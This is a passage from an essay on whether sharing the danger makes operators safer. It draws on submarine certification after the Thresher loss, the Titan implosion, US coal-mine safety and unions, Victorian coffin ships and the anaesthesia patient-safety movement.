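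That same month, the shipyard tested 145 of Thresher's joints with ultrasound and found 14% below standard. Sullivan notes that at this rate, more than 400 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed joints could have been below standard. The yard was behind schedule, and it stopped testing the old joints without telling the Bureau of Ships in Washington, which had ordered the tests.

Axene's successor, John Harvey, used his authority. In March 1963 he broke off a dockside rehearsal after counting 456 deficiencies, and he insisted that the yard fix 186 of them before he would consider the submarine ready for sea. But he could not reject joints that nobody had tested. The managers who knew that the testing had stopped were ashore, although 16 of the yard's officers and civilians were on board and died. The managers weren't necessarily reckless, since the Navy's court of inquiry found that the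 yard's management and workers had "a high degree of confidence" in the joints. They may have thought a failure unlikely, as well as bearing little of the harm if one happened.

The court thought that a joint had probably failed and that spray had shorted the electrical equipment, shutting down the reactor and leaving too little power to drive the submarine upwards. The crew then tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the valves. Nine days after the sinking, the Navy reproduced the freezing on Thresher's sister ship, Tinosa. The leak is less certain. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, reports that some acoustic experts doubt it, because a leak at that depth should have been loud enough to show up on the recordings of the sinking. Duncan doubts that a crew would have called such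 a leak a minor difficulty.

### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE covers only the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out or bring the submarine back to the surface after flooding. The Navy marks these parts in a set of drawings for each submarine and calls the line around them the certification boundary. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Sullivan says the Navy deliberately limits SUBSAFE to its original purpose.

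Inside the boundary, the Navy demands written evidence in four areas:

- For design, it keeps system diagrams and drawings, and updates them throughout the submarine's life.
- For material, records follow each part from the purchase contract through delivery, storage and installation. NAVSEA says they can go back as far as the quarry that supplied the metal.
- For fabrication, forms record each weld and assembly, along with the results of inspections such as X-rays.
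- For testing, forms record how the finished systems performed under pressure and in operation.

The workers sign to certify that they followed the requirements. Without this "objective quality evidence", as the Navy calls it, there can be no certificate, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

The manager in charge of the submarine then collects the records required by a checklist and presents them to a certifying official. The official's approval allows only sea trials. After the trials, a second review determines whether the submarine may dive without restrictions. From then on, anyone who opens up a certified system must sign for the work and show that they have restored it. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical parts on a fixed schedule.

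Auditors check both the submarines and the organisations that work on them. One type of audit samples the records and installed equipment of a single submarine when it is new or has just had a major overhaul. The other examines the procedures of everyone who does SUBSAFE work, including contractors, the fleet and NAVSEA's own headquarters.

Three separate offices share control. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule. The technical authority sets the standards, and only it can approve exceptions. The safety and quality assurance office manages SUBSAFE and carries out audits. All three take part in the certification meeting, and any of them can halt the process until a problem is resolved.

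These rules would have made it much harder for Portsmouth to do what it did in 1962. The yard's managers were responsible for finishing on time, and they could also end the testing without Washington's knowledge. Under SUBSAFE, skipping a required test leaves a gap in the records, and the gap holds up the submarine, so the crew no longer depend on someone ashore deciding to tell them about the missing test.

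In the 1980s, after a number of failures in SUBSAFE components, a senior review found complacency "fostered by past success" and a growing tendency to treat standards as goals. Thousands of submariners were at sea at the time, and their lives depended on those standards. Audits and incident reports revealed the decline, which the danger to the crews had not prevented. The Navy created the independent safety office in 1985.

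The Navy still uses fear in its annual training. Staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. Many of these staff work ashore and will never be in that danger.

### Rickover on board

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built up the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and ran it until 1982, put himself in danger too. Duncan reports that Rickover directed the first sea trials of the Navy's nuclear ships in person and missed only two, both because of serious illness.

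Thresher's first trials, in April 1961, show what this could achieve. The plan was to go to the new test depth in one routine dive. Axene and John Hinchey, the officer in charge of reactor work at the yard, had asked for a dive in stages, but others saw no need for it. Rickover arrived the night before, furious, and spent until two in the morning forcing through a new plan over fierce opposition. The submarine would go down a hundred feet at a time, and the crew would check the saltwater pipes at each stop. During the dive, a gauge showed far more stress on the hull than expected. Rickover ordered the dive stopped, even though he thought, correctly, that the gauge was probably wrong.

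Axene was going on the dive as well, and he had seen the same danger earlier. The risk to himself gave Axene a reason to object, but it took Rickover's rank to change the plan. Rickover was also formally responsible for the trials, so it is impossible to say how much of his anger came from knowing he would be on board. His exposure was brief, too, and he wasn't there in May, when Thresher first reached its test depth and a joint in a small saltwater line failed.

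Rickover did much of his safety work ashore. In 1961 he ordered welded joints for the seawater pipes that ran through reactor compartments, while most of the submarine kept brazed joints. In June 1962 the Navy set off explosions near Thresher to test its resistance to shock. Of the 28 brazed joints that failed, only one was in the reactor compartment, and it wasn't in a saltwater line. Flooding at either end of the submarine put the crew in equal danger, but Rickover had authority over only some of the pipes.

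Williams (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, quotes Rickover's explanation of his obsession with safety: "I have a son. I love my son." He wanted everything he made to be so safe that he would be happy to have his son operate it. This test relies on imagined shared fate, so it could work for a designer who never goes to sea, and it would still apply after the trials were over. But it depends on the designer taking it seriously, and an outsider can't check that the way they can check whether an admiral is on board.

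The Navy made some of this exposure routine. Sullivan says that many submarine designers and senior managers, from both NAVSEA and its contractors, go on each submarine's sea trials. They might well take more care over a certificate if they were about to rely on it. But in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, Rickover (1979) complained that people always expected him to have a simple gimmick, and said that trying to pick out one element as the key would not work. The elements he listed included cautious design, signed inspections, frequent audits and years of training.

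### Other reasons for the record

SUBSAFE can't account for the whole drop from 16 losses to one, because many of the earlier losses had nothing to do with leaks. Cox's list includes 18 commissioned submarines that sank or were wrecked in accidents while under way between 1915 and 1963, not counting those lost to friendly fire or faulty torpedoes. (This total differs from Sullivan's because it depends on how one counts.) Five of them flooded or failed in a dive, which is the kind of accident SUBSAFE addresses. Another five collided with other vessels, five ran aground, one caught fire, and two sank for unknown reasons. Six of the 18 sank during the Second World War, when crews took risks they wouldn't have taken in peacetime.

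Nuclear power probably explains much of the fall in collisions. Diesel submarines had to surface often to recharge their batteries, and nuclear ones can stay under for months.

The Navy has lost very few submarines in peacetime since 1945. Not counting Thresher, whose loss sets the dividing line, it lost two in the 18 years before SUBSAFE and one in the next 60. If the yearly risk had stayed the same, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. The pipe failures of 1960 and 1961 are better evidence that the Navy had a serious problem to fix.

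Better steel is an unlikely explanation. Thresher's hull was already made of HY-80, the stronger steel that the Navy chose in 1955 for all new submarines, and shipyards had trouble with cracks in HY-80 welds. The number of nuclear submarines at risk also grew, from 26 in operation in October 1962 to 115 by 1979, although the Navy was retiring diesel submarines over the same period.

Money mattered, since SUBSAFE was expensive. But Duncan reports that shipbuilding funds had almost doubled in the years before Thresher sank, while the Bureau of Ships was under orders to cut its civilian staff and engineering officers by 20%. The Navy had been spending more on building submarines without enough people to check them. After the sinking, it also changed crew training, fitted a simpler emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks, and limited how deep submarines could dive until it had modified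 them. These measures and SUBSAFE came from the same investigations, and the loss figures can't show which did the most good.

Soviet submariners were in just as much danger as American ones. According to Cox, at least seven Soviet or Russian submarines sank with crews aboard between 1968 and 2000, including the Kursk, which lost all 118 men. The US Navy lost one in that period. The fleets differed in size and in many other ways, but as with the airlines, operators who shared the danger had very different safety records.

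The American loss was USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. It wasn't SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan told Congress that the evidence indicated SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. That conclusion seems too strong, because NAVSEA says the cause is unknown and the court of inquiry reached no definite conclusion, although it listed a torpedo accident first among the possible causes. According to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1999), leaking valves had limited Scorpion to 300 feet, 200 feet shallower than the SUBSAFE restrictions required. A vice admiral told the court that the submarine's overall condition was above average. If a leak did sink Scorpion, its loss is evidence for certification, and the Navy has never lost a certified submarine.

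### The Titan submersible

On 18 June 2023, the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. One of them was Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, which built and operated the vessel. He had led its design and was piloting it, so he had a great deal of control over the risk he shared with his passengers.

After a two-year investigation, the US Coast Guard concluded in August 2025 that the deaths were preventable. According to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*, the Coast Guard's board found that the main contributing factors were OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. Titan had no certificate from a classification society, an independent body that checks a vessel against published standards. In 2018, submersible industry specialists warned Rush in a letter that his approach could lead to catastrophe.

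OceanGate fired its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, in 2018 after he wrote a report on Titan's safety problems, and later sued him. The Coast Guard's board found that the company used firings and threats of firing to discourage employees and contractors from raising concerns.

The hull, which was made of layers of carbon fibre, also showed signs of damage before it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in October 2025. *NTSB Report on the Titan Loss* (Ladkin, 2025) notes that at the end of Dive 80 there were very loud noises and clear signs that the layers were separating. OceanGate had sensors on the hull, but *NTSB Finds OceanGate's Poor Design and Missed Damage Led to Titan Disaster* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the company's analysis of their data was flawed. *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (Fatimah, 2025) adds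 that the company hadn't tested Titan adequately and didn't know the submersible was damaged. Titan made seven more dives after Dive 80, then imploded on Dive 88.

Rush's life was at stake, and he could have cancelled any dive. But his belief factor was very low, and no amount of extra exposure could have corrected it. He may also have wanted to save the money and time that certification takes, but a man who understood the danger would probably not have got into the submersible.

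His belief wasn't just bad luck either, because he had dismissed or ignored the people most likely to correct it. OceanGate's customers could see the chief executive in the pilot's seat, which was good evidence that he thought Titan was safe but no evidence that he was right.

In 1961 Rickover stopped a dive because of a gauge that he thought was probably wrong, whereas OceanGate kept diving after loud noises and sensor data that turned out to be right. Rickover told Congress in 1979 that people running advanced technology must "resist the human inclination to hope that things will work out". He thought this was especially hard for someone who had spent a lot of time and energy on a project and felt possessive about it. That fairly describes Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, who piloted his own design. Rush also effectively set the technical standards, ran the programme and decided whether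 it was safe. The Navy gives those jobs to three separate offices, and any one of them could have kept a submarine in port after a noise like the one on Dive 80.

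## What happens in mines, where workers bear the danger and owners decide?

Stockton Rush faced Titan's dangers himself and also decided how much of them to accept. In most mines, the miners work under the roof and breathe the air, but owners and senior managers, who are usually above ground, decide how much to spend on roof supports and ventilation. Early coal mining was unsafe even though its workers were exposed to the danger, so that exposure is not enough to make an industry safe.

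Coal mining in the United States was once extremely dangerous. In 1907, the worst year, 3,242 of about 680,000 miners died, or 1 in 210, according to *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the US mining regulator. In 2025, 8 of about 62,000 died, or 1 in 7,800.

Miners faced the danger in both years, so their exposure can't explain the 37-fold fall in their death rate. The rate fell unevenly. It barely changed between 1900, when 3.3 of every 1,000 miners died, and 1930, when 3.2 did. In 1970 it was 1.8, higher than in 1950, but by 1980 it was 0.5. The Coal Act of 1969, which opened the way to federal safety enforcement in every coal mine, probably accounts for some of that drop. Some of it also reflects who was counted, because MSHA began including office workers in 1973 and a growing share of miners worked on the surface, where there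 is no mine roof to collapse.

British miners were just as exposed to danger as American miners but died much less often. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* gives death rates for 1900–1904 of 3.53 per 1,000 workers in American soft-coal mines and 1.28 in British mines. He attributes the difference to geology, prices and law. British coal was deep and expensive, so companies dug out nearly all of it and packed waste rock into the gaps to hold up the roof. Their miners worked close together, where supervisors could watch them, and did little blasting. American coal was cheap and near the surface. Companies held up the roof with timber and pillars of unmined coal, and miners worked in separate rooms and blasted a lot. American companies also lost very little money when a miner died.

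### Pay by the ton

In 1916 Jim Hurd was cutting and loading coal in a Virginia mine when he heard the roof creak and rumble. He normally set timbers to hold it up. Later that day he left his working place to help another man move a tie for the coal-car tracks, and slate fell from the roof and fatally injured him. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Framing the Issues*, use his death to show how the law divided responsibility. The slate fell in an entryway, where the company had to keep the roof safe, so its lawyers expected to lose in court. Hurd's brother demanded $8,000 and the family settled for $2,500. If Hurd had died in his own working place because he hadn't set a prop, the company could have blamed him and might have paid nothing.

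Miners therefore had a lot of control over one of their main dangers, the roof of their own room, and their lives depended on it. But most American miners were paid by the ton, so they earned nothing while setting a prop. Aldrich says safety often took second place when it interfered with production. Unlike an airline captain, a miner who stopped to make things safe bore nearly the whole cost himself. He also worked out of sight, with nobody to tell him to stop. Since the roof usually held, a miner who put off the prop until he had filled the car would normally have come to no harm, which could easily have persuaded him that waiting was safe.

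### When employers had to pay

Reformers expected employers to prevent more accidents if they had to pay for them. Under the old rules, an employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had known the risk, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the victim was partly to blame. About half of bereaved families got nothing, and the others typically got about a year's income. State legislatures passed employers' liability laws, which weakened these defences, and workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for workplace accidents regardless of fault. Most states passed their compensation laws between 1911 and 1921.

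In coal mining, employers' liability laws were associated with a 20% higher death rate and workers' compensation laws with a 28% higher one, according to a study by Fishback summarised in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000). The study compared the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, allowing for mining regulations, coal prices, the use of cutting machines, days the mines were open, and strikes. Using a slightly different sample, David Buffum found death rates 25% and 19% higher, respectively.

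Fishback argues that the new laws made miners less careful and gave employers little reason to prevent it. A miner who expected compensation could work faster and take more risks with the roof. To stop him, the company would have needed enough supervisors to check every room constantly, which would have cost more than paying the claims. A supervisor could spend a whole day walking through a mine to visit sixty men. Companies responded with first-aid teams and safety training, but these evidently didn't offset the extra risk-taking.

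The opposite seems to have happened in factories, where a foreman could see sixty men in two hours and the company could put a permanent guard on a blade. James Chelius found that both kinds of law reduced deaths from machinery in 26 states. But when Buffum reworked the same data, he could not rule out, in some versions of his analysis, that workers' compensation had no effect. He also found that a 1906 federal liability law made railroads safer.

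Fishback and Kantor accept that better reporting of deaths might explain part of the rise in coal mining's death rate. The rise is also surprisingly large, because the law gave miners little financial reason to take more risk. Fishback's figures imply a starting rate of about 5 deaths a year per 1,000 men, so a 28% rise adds about a 1 in 700 chance of dying each year. Under New Jersey's law, which many states copied, a widow could expect payments worth about two and a half years of her husband's income, compared with about half a year's under the old system. Multiplying the two extra years' income by 1 in 700 gives an expected gain of less than a day's pay a year, and few miners would knowingly accept that much extra danger for that amount.

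More likely, miners were thinking about broken legs and crushed hands, which were far more common than deaths and also covered by the new laws. The shortcuts that cause these injuries sometimes kill miners too. Fishback and Kantor similarly note that deaths and injuries should rise and fall together if the same careless act can cause either.

If the explanation is right, the coal study supports part of the argument for shared fate, because miners took less care with the hazard they controlled when the law relieved them of some of the financial loss. But the change in money was enough to alter their behaviour even though they still risked their own lives, so physical danger didn't outweigh everything else they considered.

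Fishback and Kantor say miners were "certainly not" worse off, since they had chosen to trade some safety for higher earnings. That follows only if the miners knew how big the risk was. In the earlier model, a miner with a low belief factor would have accepted more danger than he realised, and the higher earnings might not have made up for it.

Veljanovski's *The Impact of Employers' Liability on 19th‐Century U.K. Coalmining Fatalities* (2021), by contrast, found little evidence that the liability laws of 1880 and 1897 affected death rates in British coal mines between 1873 and 1914. He suggests that wages may have adjusted to offset the cost of compensation. Closer supervision in British mines may also have left less room for miners to change how they worked, though that is only a guess.

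### Upper Big Branch

A miner can prop up the roof where he works, but he can't ventilate the whole mine himself. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 of the 48 American coal miners who died on the job that year. MSHA concluded that a coal-cutting machine had probably ignited a small pocket of methane. The machine was cutting through sandstone with worn bits, and it was missing seven of the water nozzles that should have cooled the hot metal. The burning methane then set off coal dust, which carried the explosion through more than two miles of tunnels.

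Mines prevent coal dust explosions by spreading powdered limestone, called rock dust. The US Bureau of Mines tested it as early as 1908. At Upper Big Branch, two men did the rock-dusting for the whole mine, part-time and with unreliable equipment, according to *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), an independent panel's report to the state's governor. In the ten days before the explosion, the mine carried out only 11% of the rock-dusting that its examiners had requested.

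Many miners had noticed something was wrong. On the day of the explosion, Joshua Williams, who bolted the roof, saw dust blowing the wrong way and told his foreman, who said he would figure it out. Williams never heard back. David Farley, repairing pumps in chest-high water, felt almost no air moving and stripped to his boxer shorts because of the heat. Stanley Stewart, a miner for 34 years, later told Congress that the mine had been "a ticking time bomb".

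Hindsight sharpens such memories, and miners who got out that afternoon also called the day "normal" and "typical". The miners' union, the United Mine Workers of America, probably got the balance right when it wrote that "everyone who worked there knew something was off", but that they didn't know how bad it was (UMWA, 2011).

The company was partly responsible for their ignorance. Massey didn't tell miners, or even section foremen, about changes to the ventilation. MSHA found that the company kept two sets of books, an official one that regulators and miners could read and an internal one that listed some hazards the official one left out. In the model's terms, the managers were keeping the miners' belief factor low.

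Miners who did act on what they knew risked punishment. Brian Collins, a foreman, found too little air on his section and stopped coal cutting for about an hour while he had the problem fixed. The next day a vice president of the Massey subsidiary that ran the mine suspended him for three days for "poor work performance". Dean Jones, another foreman and one of the 29 who died, also stopped work for lack of air. His wife said the subsidiary's president sent him a message to "get it in the coal". MSHA reports that someone overheard the same president threatening to get rid of a whole crew if it didn't start producing.

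Leaving was expensive too. Massey offered higher pay and bonuses to miners who agreed to stay for three years. Those who quit early or were fired for poor performance had to repay the extra money, including the part that had gone in tax, and couldn't work for a competitor within 90 miles. MSHA had a free phone line for anonymous complaints, but in roughly the four years before the explosion, no miner at Upper Big Branch used it or complained in any other way about conditions underground.

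Being in danger didn't always make people careful, even when they were free to be. One foreman was responsible for checking for gas in a critical area near the coal face, and his life depended on the readings as much as his crew's did. Data from his methane detector showed that he hadn't turned it on for at least 25 shifts in the six weeks before the disaster, although he recorded gas readings in the official book. He testified that the detector had got wet and that he sometimes borrowed another. McAteer and colleagues suggest that when managers ignore the hazards that examiners report, some examiners conclude that the work doesn't matter.

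Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, whom a jury later convicted of conspiring to break mine safety rules, received production figures from Upper Big Branch every half hour. Fines gave him little reason to monitor safety as closely. Between 2000 and 2009, MSHA proposed nearly $2 million in penalties at the mine. Massey contested many of them and paid about $658,000. The type of coal-cutting system used there can produce 2,300 tons an hour, so at $50 a ton, the fines paid over ten years equaled the value of less than six hours of full output.

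MSHA had an interest in blaming Massey because it had been regulating the mine, and Massey argued that MSHA had forced it to make dangerous changes to the ventilation. McAteer once ran MSHA, but his panel criticised the agency for not using all its powers and still held Massey mainly responsible. Both reports rely heavily on the miners' testimony. Eighteen company officials, including Blankenship, refused to answer questions.

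### Coffin ships

The miners at Upper Big Branch risked their jobs if they refused to work. In Victorian Britain, a sailor signed a contract before a voyage, often without having seen the ship, and a magistrate could jail him for several weeks if he then refused to sail. Sailors called the worst vessels "coffin ships" because they were rotten or overloaded and likely to sink.

The owner stayed ashore, and insurance covered the ship. If he had insured an old ship for more than it was worth, he could make money when it sank. In the earlier model, his share of the loss would then be negative. The sailors had the strongest reason to keep an unsafe ship in port because their lives were at risk, but the law punished them for trying.

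Samuel Plimsoll, a Member of Parliament, campaigned against coffin ships in the 1870s, including in his 1873 book *Our Seamen*. It is unclear how many owners knowingly sent out dangerous ships. Plimsoll relied heavily on anecdotes, and at least one shipowner sued him for libel. Some of the losses must have come from bad weather and bad luck.

In 1876 Parliament required ships to carry a load line, a mark on the hull showing how deep a loaded ship may safely sit in the water. But owners could choose where to paint the line, so the rule was nearly useless against the owners it was aimed at. Parliament did not take that choice away from them until 1890. A properly placed line let anyone on the dock see that a ship was overloaded, so a sailor no longer had to rely on his own word against the owner's.

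### Unions and the power to stop work

American miners now have much more legal protection than Victorian sailors did. The law protects a miner who refuses to work because of a reasonable, good-faith belief that the job is dangerous, and it bars companies from punishing miners who report hazards. The men at Upper Big Branch had these rights too, but they had no union, and so no one to back them up when they used them.

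In a mine with a UMWA contract, a safety committee of miners can carry out its own inspections, accompany federal inspectors and speak up for individual miners. Under the union's agreement with a large group of coal companies, the committee can also shut down a hazardous section in extreme cases. Because the companies have already agreed to this power, a committee that stops work is harder to suspend than a single foreman like Collins.

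Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, tested whether this makes mines safer, using records from 2,645 underground soft-coal mines between 1993 and 2010. She compared union and non-union mines, allowing for size, age, productivity, district, past penalties and other differences. Her main concern was that non-union miners might hide injuries for fear of reprisals, which would make their mines look safer than they were. So she separated deaths and obvious injuries, such as amputations, fractures and burns, from injuries like strains that are easier to leave unreported. The table shows how the rates at union mines differed from those at comparable non-union mines.

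| Period | Deaths | Obvious ("traumatic") injuries | Other injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2010 | 65% lower | 24% lower | 35% higher |
| 1993–1998 | 62% lower | 8% lower | 50% higher |
| 1999–2004 | 67% lower | 33% lower | 25% higher |
| 2005–2010 | 45% lower | 31% lower | 27% higher |

Over the whole period, the plausible range was 29% to 83% fewer deaths and 14% to 32% fewer obvious injuries. The figures for shorter periods are less certain, especially for deaths. The 45% figure for deaths in the last period could easily be due to chance, and so could the 8% figure for obvious injuries in the first.

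Union mines also reported more of the injuries that are easy to hide. Union miners may have exaggerated some of these, but more likely non-union miners kept quiet about theirs. An MSHA audit found that the Upper Big Branch mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as it had reported. If union miners are more willing to report injuries, the union provides some of what Reason called a reporting culture.

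Morantz didn't randomly assign unions to mines, so something else could explain the difference. Union miners were older and possibly more experienced, and she had no data on miners' ages at each mine. Most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make the true benefit larger than it looks. But Morantz admits that the worst employers might be the best at keeping unions out, and Massey was hostile to anyone who questioned its safety. In the 164 mines that gained or lost a union during the period, deaths were 62% lower in the union years, but obvious injuries were only about 10% lower, which could be due to chance. Most of those mines had been through an upheaval, such as a change of owner or a collapse in production, so they are a poor sample.

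Earlier studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found no safety benefit from unions, and some found more injuries at union mines. Morantz favors the explanation that the union needed time to train people to use their powers well. One union official told her that "it can take a generation to institutionalize a robust safety culture". In the largest quarter of mines, union status was associated with 30% fewer obvious injuries. In the smallest quarter there was no reduction, perhaps because a small mine has too few people to run an active committee.

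Miners at union and non-union mines face the same danger, so the difference in deaths can't come from exposure. Much of it probably comes from what miners can do about a hazard once they have seen it.

### The du Pont powder mills

Owners could also share the danger themselves, as the du Pont family did. E. I. du Pont founded his gunpowder mills on Brandywine Creek in Delaware in 1802 and built his house on the slope above them. An explosion in 1818 killed more than 30 workers and injured his wife, and another in 1857 killed his son Alexis. The ruins show that the mill buildings had three thick stone walls and a light fourth side facing the creek, so that a blast would go out over the water.

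The company has long said that its founder barred workers from entering a new or rebuilt mill until a senior manager had operated it himself. If managers followed this rule, it would be an almost perfect example of shared fate, because the person who approved the machinery would be the first to find out whether it was safe. But the story comes mainly from the company's own safety literature, and even a genuine written rule wouldn't prove that managers obeyed it. There is much better evidence that the family lived beside the works and that explosions there killed and injured some of them.

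It is hard to tell whether du Pont's living there made his mills safer than his competitors', because he also understood gunpowder better than most of them and needed skilled workers who would stay. Sharing the danger may have led the owners to reduce it, but explosions continued to kill workers for more than a century, until the company stopped making powder on the Brandywine.

Aldrich reports that safety at DuPont improved dramatically between the two world wars. By then it was a large corporation headquartered in a Wilmington office building. Aldrich credits the improvement at DuPont and other large companies to the higher cost of accidents under the new compensation laws, and to safety departments and committees that included workers and managers.

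## Can an industry be safe when its operators are out of danger?

DuPont's safety record improved after its senior managers moved to an office building that no powder explosion could reach. In some industries the operators are out of danger too. Anaesthetists and air traffic controllers can make fatal mistakes without risking their own lives. Neither job has a terrible safety record, so shared danger can't be the only thing that makes people careful.

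### Anaesthesia

Patients under a general anaesthetic often can't breathe for themselves. The anaesthetist supplies oxygen, usually through a tube into the windpipe. If a hose comes loose or the tube goes into the gullet instead, the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes. In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, a bioengineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues borrowed methods from aviation accident research to study such mistakes. They reported in *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* that human error contributed to 82% of preventable accidents and equipment failure accounted for 14%. The most frequent incident was a disconnected breathing circuit.

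*The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021) describes a "dual crisis" of safety and malpractice insurance that anaesthetists faced by the early 1980s. In April 1982 an American television programme told viewers that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthesia that year. Anaesthetists' insurance premiums were also rising sharply, because they made up 3% of insured doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid to injured patients, according to *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999).

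An individual anaesthetist could learn little from experience about why patients died. At the often quoted rate for the early 1980s of 2 deaths per 10,000 anaesthetics, someone who gave 1,000 a year would have a patient die about once in five years, and each death might have a different cause. So in 1984 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to pool evidence from closed malpractice claims. Volunteer anaesthetists visited insurance companies to read the files, which held hospital records, staff statements and expert reviews. By 1999 they had collected more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers.

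*Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) analysed 1,541 of these claims. Breathing problems led to 34% of them, and 85% of those cases ended in death or brain damage. The reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented 72% of the breathing cases. Knowing how each case had ended probably made the warning signs look clearer to them than they had been at the time, but hindsight doesn't explain why the same few failures kept recurring.

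Harvard's hospitals had already acted on similar evidence. In PSQH's *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership*, Cooper recalls that James Holzer, who ran loss prevention at the hospitals' insurer, CRICO, asked the heads of anaesthesia to deal with the causes of claims. Most insurers and doctors' groups were instead fighting claims in court and lobbying for laws to limit payouts. A Harvard committee read CRICO's closed claims and decided that poor monitoring was the most important common failure. It published minimum standards in 1986.

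These standards required the anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout and check the patient's blood pressure regularly, which most already did. The committee kept the requirements mild so that older colleagues would accept having a standard at all. It even left out the pulse oximeter, a device that shines light through the skin to measure oxygen in the blood, and the argument over this nearly split the committee. The ASA adopted national standards in 1986 and later required oximeters. It also later required monitoring of carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which shows whether the breathing tube is in the windpipe.

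Ellison Pierce, the ASA's president in 1984, also led the creation of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) in 1985. According to *The APSF at 25* (Eichhorn, 2010), the foundation's executive committee included Pierce, Cooper, Holzer and the chief executives of two equipment makers. The foundation paid for research, promoted simulator training and mailed a free newsletter to 45,000 people. The equipment makers stood to gain if hospitals bought more monitors, but they also helped fund the foundation.

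Insurers then began to reward safer practice. From 1987 a state-controlled insurer in Massachusetts gave discounts of 15 to 20% to anaesthetists who followed the ASA standards and used both kinds of monitor, according to *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990). Insurers in Alabama, Indiana, Kansas, Texas and other states offered similar discounts, and one in Louisiana made oximeters compulsory. Premiums fell substantially. Medical Economics reported in about 2005 that the average anaesthetist's premium in 1985, $18,112, was about 59% higher after inflation than the average at the time of the report.

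### How much safer did anaesthesia become?

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, reported that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from 2 per 10,000 in the 1980s to about 1 per 200,000 or 300,000. That would be at least a 40-fold improvement. Lagasse (2002) pointed out in *Anesthesia safety* that the source the Institute cited didn't identify the studies behind these figures, and suspected that the low figure came from a study that counted only deaths during surgery, only among fairly healthy patients, and only where anaesthesia was solely to blame.

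To see how much the definition matters, Lagasse examined about 184,000 anaesthetics given between 1992 and 1999 in two hospital networks. Panels of anaesthetists reviewed every death within two days of a procedure and decided whether an error by the anaesthetist had contributed. The table shows the death rate under increasingly narrow definitions.

| Deaths counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
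| An anaesthetist's error contributed | 14 | 1 in 13,000 |
| The error made a major contribution | 4 | 1 in 46,000 |
| An error contributed and legal action followed | 3 | 1 in 61,000 |
| As above, in healthy or mildly ill patients only | 1 | 1 in 127,000 |

The same hospitals look almost ten times safer in the last row than in the first. If the early figure of 2 per 10,000 was based on as broad a count of deaths as the first row, the true improvement was less than threefold, but nobody can be sure how those deaths were counted. Eichhorn, who chaired the Harvard committee and so has a reason to think well of its work, estimates a 10- to 20-fold improvement for healthy patients having routine anaesthetics. Surgeons now also operate on sicker patients, which would hide some of the progress in the averages.

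Insurance records suggest that at least the worst accidents became much rarer. Pierce (1989), in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*, reported that CRICO had seen no major catastrophes during surgery in about 280,000 anaesthetics since August 1985. At the state-controlled Massachusetts insurer, he counted 27 major claims for oxygen starvation in the 18 months before the end of 1986 and none in 1988. Turpin also reports no such claims at that insurer in 1988, but gives a lower starting figure of six to eight a year, so the size of the fall is unclear.

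### Technology or incentive?

Pierce wrote that people "hotly debated" the reasons for the improvement. He gave much of the credit to standards and monitors, but he also listed better training, better recruits and better-run departments.

Cochrane's *Does monitoring oxygen level with a pulse oximeter during and after surgery* reviewed studies that randomly assigned 22,992 patients to have an oximeter or not. The oximeters helped staff detect and reduce low oxygen, but patients who had them were no less likely to suffer complications or die. This is good evidence that oximeters don't prevent common complications, but it is little evidence about catastrophes. Even at 2 deaths per 10,000, anaesthesia would have killed only four or five of these patients, too few to show a difference between the groups.

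The pattern of malpractice claims is better evidence that monitors worked. Cheney notes that deaths and brain damage from poor ventilation or a breathing tube in the gullet, which monitors can reveal, made up a smaller share of claims after monitors spread. The share from difficulty inserting the tube, which monitors can't prevent, stayed fairly constant. These shares are not accident rates, but better recruits or better-run departments seem unlikely to have reduced only the failures that monitors detect.

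Money clearly motivated the leaders. A California insurer quoted in APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* said that anaesthetists realised they had to help control their losses "if they were to remain an insurable specialty". It is less clear that the discounts changed what individual anaesthetists did. A Colorado insurer issued safety guidelines but didn't require anyone to follow them or offer a discount, and claims fell there too. Other doctors also faced rising premiums, but few responded the same way.

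The premiums seem to have mattered mostly because they made somebody look for the causes. In the earlier model, the claims files raised the belief factor, b, by showing anaesthetists a risk too rare for any one of them to see. The discounts raised s only a little, but they depended on using a monitor, which an insurer can check, rather than on avoiding a rare death.

### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers work in towers and radar rooms and never board the aircraft they direct. Their main rule is to keep those aircraft apart. Over most of the United States, those at cruising height must usually stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

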